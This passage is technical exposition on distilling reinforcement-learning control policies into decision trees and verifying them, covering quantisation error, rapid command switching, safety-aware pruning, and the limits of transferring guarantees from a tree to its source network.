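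A tree's paths also make proofs easier. König and colleagues divide the possible states at the tree's thresholds, so that the tree gives the same command throughout each piece. They then calculate where the system's dynamics move each piece and divide again. If a piece reaches an unsafe state, they trace it back several steps and retrain the tree from there. For a simulated car that must rock back and forth to escape a valley, this produced a tree with a complete proof in 53 of 60 attempts, compared with 46 when retraining used ordinary starting states. On the pole-balancing task, the number of pieces grew until the computer ran out of memory, and no proof reached 200 steps.

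### Quantisation error and rapid switching

A leaf of an ordinary tree gives the same command throughout its region, while the teacher's command usually varies. The difference is the quantisation error:

e(s) = teacher's command in state s − tree's command in state s

The leaf that moves the quadrotor left stores the average of the teacher's recorded sideways speeds. Suppose the recorded pillars are spread evenly between 1.4 and 3.4 metres ahead, and the teacher's speed rises steadily from 0.5 metres per second at the far end to 1.5 at the near end. The leaf then stores 1 metre per second. The error, measured as the teacher's speed minus the leaf's, is −0.5 at 3.4 metres, zero at 2.4 metres and 0.5 at 1.4 metres, and its root-mean-square value is 0.29. Splitting the leaf in the middle halves both the largest error and the root-mean-square error. Reducing the largest error to 0.05 would take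 ten leaves, even with distance as the only input.

The jumps between leaves can also cause rapid switching. Suppose a tree controls pitch with two leaves. One commands 20 degrees per second nose-up when the nose is too low, and the other commands 20 degrees per second nose-down when it is too high. At 50 decisions per second, each command moves the nose by 0.4 degrees. If the nose is 0.1 degrees too low, it is 0.3 degrees too high one step later, then 0.1 degrees too low again. The command reverses 50 times a second for the rest of the flight. This controller would pass the earlier requirement to settle within 2 degrees, so a separate requirement should limit switching, for example by setting a maximum number of reversals per second.

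The tree on the cart behaved similarly. The pole rocked between two angles while the force changed direction rapidly, whereas the teacher's force varied smoothly. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that such switching could wear out real hardware, though they report no switching rate. They suggest smoothing the commands with a filter but have not tried this. A filter would also delay the commands, so a tester would have to repeat the clearance tests with it in place.

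Putting a formula in each leaf may be a better remedy. In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) fit a linear formula for every command and also allow questions that combine several inputs, so nobody has to invent a quantity like pole urgency by hand. In the example above, the formula "speed = 2.2 − 0.5x" would remove the quantisation error without extra leaves. On nine control tasks, their trees were smaller than those from existing methods and imitated the teacher more accurately. However, the command can still jump where two leaves meet, and boundary tests become harder to place when a threshold depends on several inputs.

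### Pruning a tree that is too large to read

Harder tasks need larger trees. For a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree with 9,757 nodes to reach 96 per cent of the teacher's reward. An engineer can still follow one path through such a tree but cannot understand the whole tree.

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, compared three ways of shrinking trees that started with up to 1,024 leaves. One cuts every path at a fixed length, and another removes questions where nearly all the recorded commands already agree. The third removes the nodes that the policy visits least, runs the smaller tree and undoes the change if the reward falls too far. It gave the best results on most tasks. On pole balancing, it reduced a tree from eight leaves to six without loss. The results for a simulated lunar lander were less regular:

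| Leaves | Share of the teacher's reward |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 89.8% |
| 116 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 78.4% |

The tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 116, so an engineer should not stop pruning at the first drop in reward. But the rewards varied widely from run to run, so part of the difference may be chance. Ringer and Tokic did not test whether people understand the smaller trees better.

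Removing rarely visited nodes is risky for safety requirements, because a controller rarely uses its emergency responses. If a branch that avoids a sudden obstacle matters in one flight in 1,000, deleting it may barely change the average reward. *dtControl2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský et al., 2026) addresses this by calculating the loss exactly. The tool accepts a smaller tree only if its probability of success, or another chosen measure, stays within a limit ε of the best possible value.

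In the example, a robot on a hillside grid must reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and each move has a 10 per cent chance of sliding it south. An exact tree for its controller had 33 nodes. Leaving out irrelevant states, such as those the robot never reaches, reduced the tree to 21 nodes with no loss. With ε = 0.001, five nodes were enough, but the smallest tree allows a slight risk of sliding into an obstacle. The safety requirement should therefore determine ε. The calculation also needs a model with a finite number of states and known probabilities, which engineers rarely have for a quadrotor in wind.

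### Flying the tree or the network

If the tree passes a test, the network may still fail it, and a fault in the tree may not exist in the network. In a simplified version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues found a starting position from which their 31-node tree lost. The network did not lose from that position, but they could not tell whether it lost from other positions.

Results for a decision tree are hard to transfer to the neural network it was distilled from, as *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) shows. The study distilled the policies of five simulated drones that search for targets together on a 20 by 20 grid. The trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9 per cent of cases, though each tree had about 1,800 questions. A model built from the trees gave a collision probability of 0.3 per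 cent, compared with 0.2 per cent in 10,000 simulated episodes with the networks.

This is close agreement, but it is not a guarantee. Farooq and Iqbal also derive a worst-case limit:

collision probability of network ≤ collision probability of tree + H · ε

Here H is the number of steps, 200, and ε is the share of decisions on which the tree and network differ, 0.021. The limit is 4.2, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. To guarantee less than 1 per cent, the tree and network could differ on only about one decision in 29,000. The simulations are more informative, but they measure the network's collision rate directly, without needing the tree.

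For a single vehicle, an engineer could try to bound the difference between the network and the tree one leaf at a time. If each question in the tree concerns one input, each leaf covers a box of inputs, and a neural network verifier can calculate how far the network's command can differ from the leaf's within that box. The bound has to be tight to be useful. In the example leaf, the network's sideways speed can be 0.5 metres per second below the tree's. A quadrotor that moved left at only 0.5 metres per second from 3.4 metres away would pass the pillar at 0.32 metres, so the tree's pass at 1.02 metres would not prove that the network passes. Leaves with formulas could make the bound much tighter.

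If the network flies without such a bound, engineers can still use the tree to choose tests for it. *MLCheck* (2021) uses a solver to find inputs on which a simpler model, trained to imitate the original, violates a requirement. It then runs those inputs on the original, so its verdict applies to the model that engineers will use. Where the two models disagree, it adds the original's output to the training data and retrains the simpler model. Flying the network keeps its smoother commands, but the tree gives no tests for behaviour it failed to copy, so the tester also needs to run a falsification search on the network itself.

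Flying the tree instead of the neural policy avoids the problem of transfer, and engineers can repair a tree by hand. For example, Bastani and colleagues added one question to their Pong tree and then proved, in under 5 seconds, that it never loses. Engineers may not need a neural policy to teach the tree either. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) searches directly for the best small tree using only a simulator, although its guarantee covers just the chosen starting states and a fixed grid of thresholds. *SPOT* (2025) also optimises the tree directly as the controller, on the grounds that a person can follow a small one by hand.

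The tree is the better choice for an attitude controller with a few physical inputs, if it passes a requirement on switching. It is a poor choice for a policy that steers by depth images, because it would need many unreadable questions about single pixels. Even the Pong tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle instead of the picture. A quadrotor with such a tree would need a separate detector to locate the pillar, and if that detector is a neural network, it needs its own requirements and tests.
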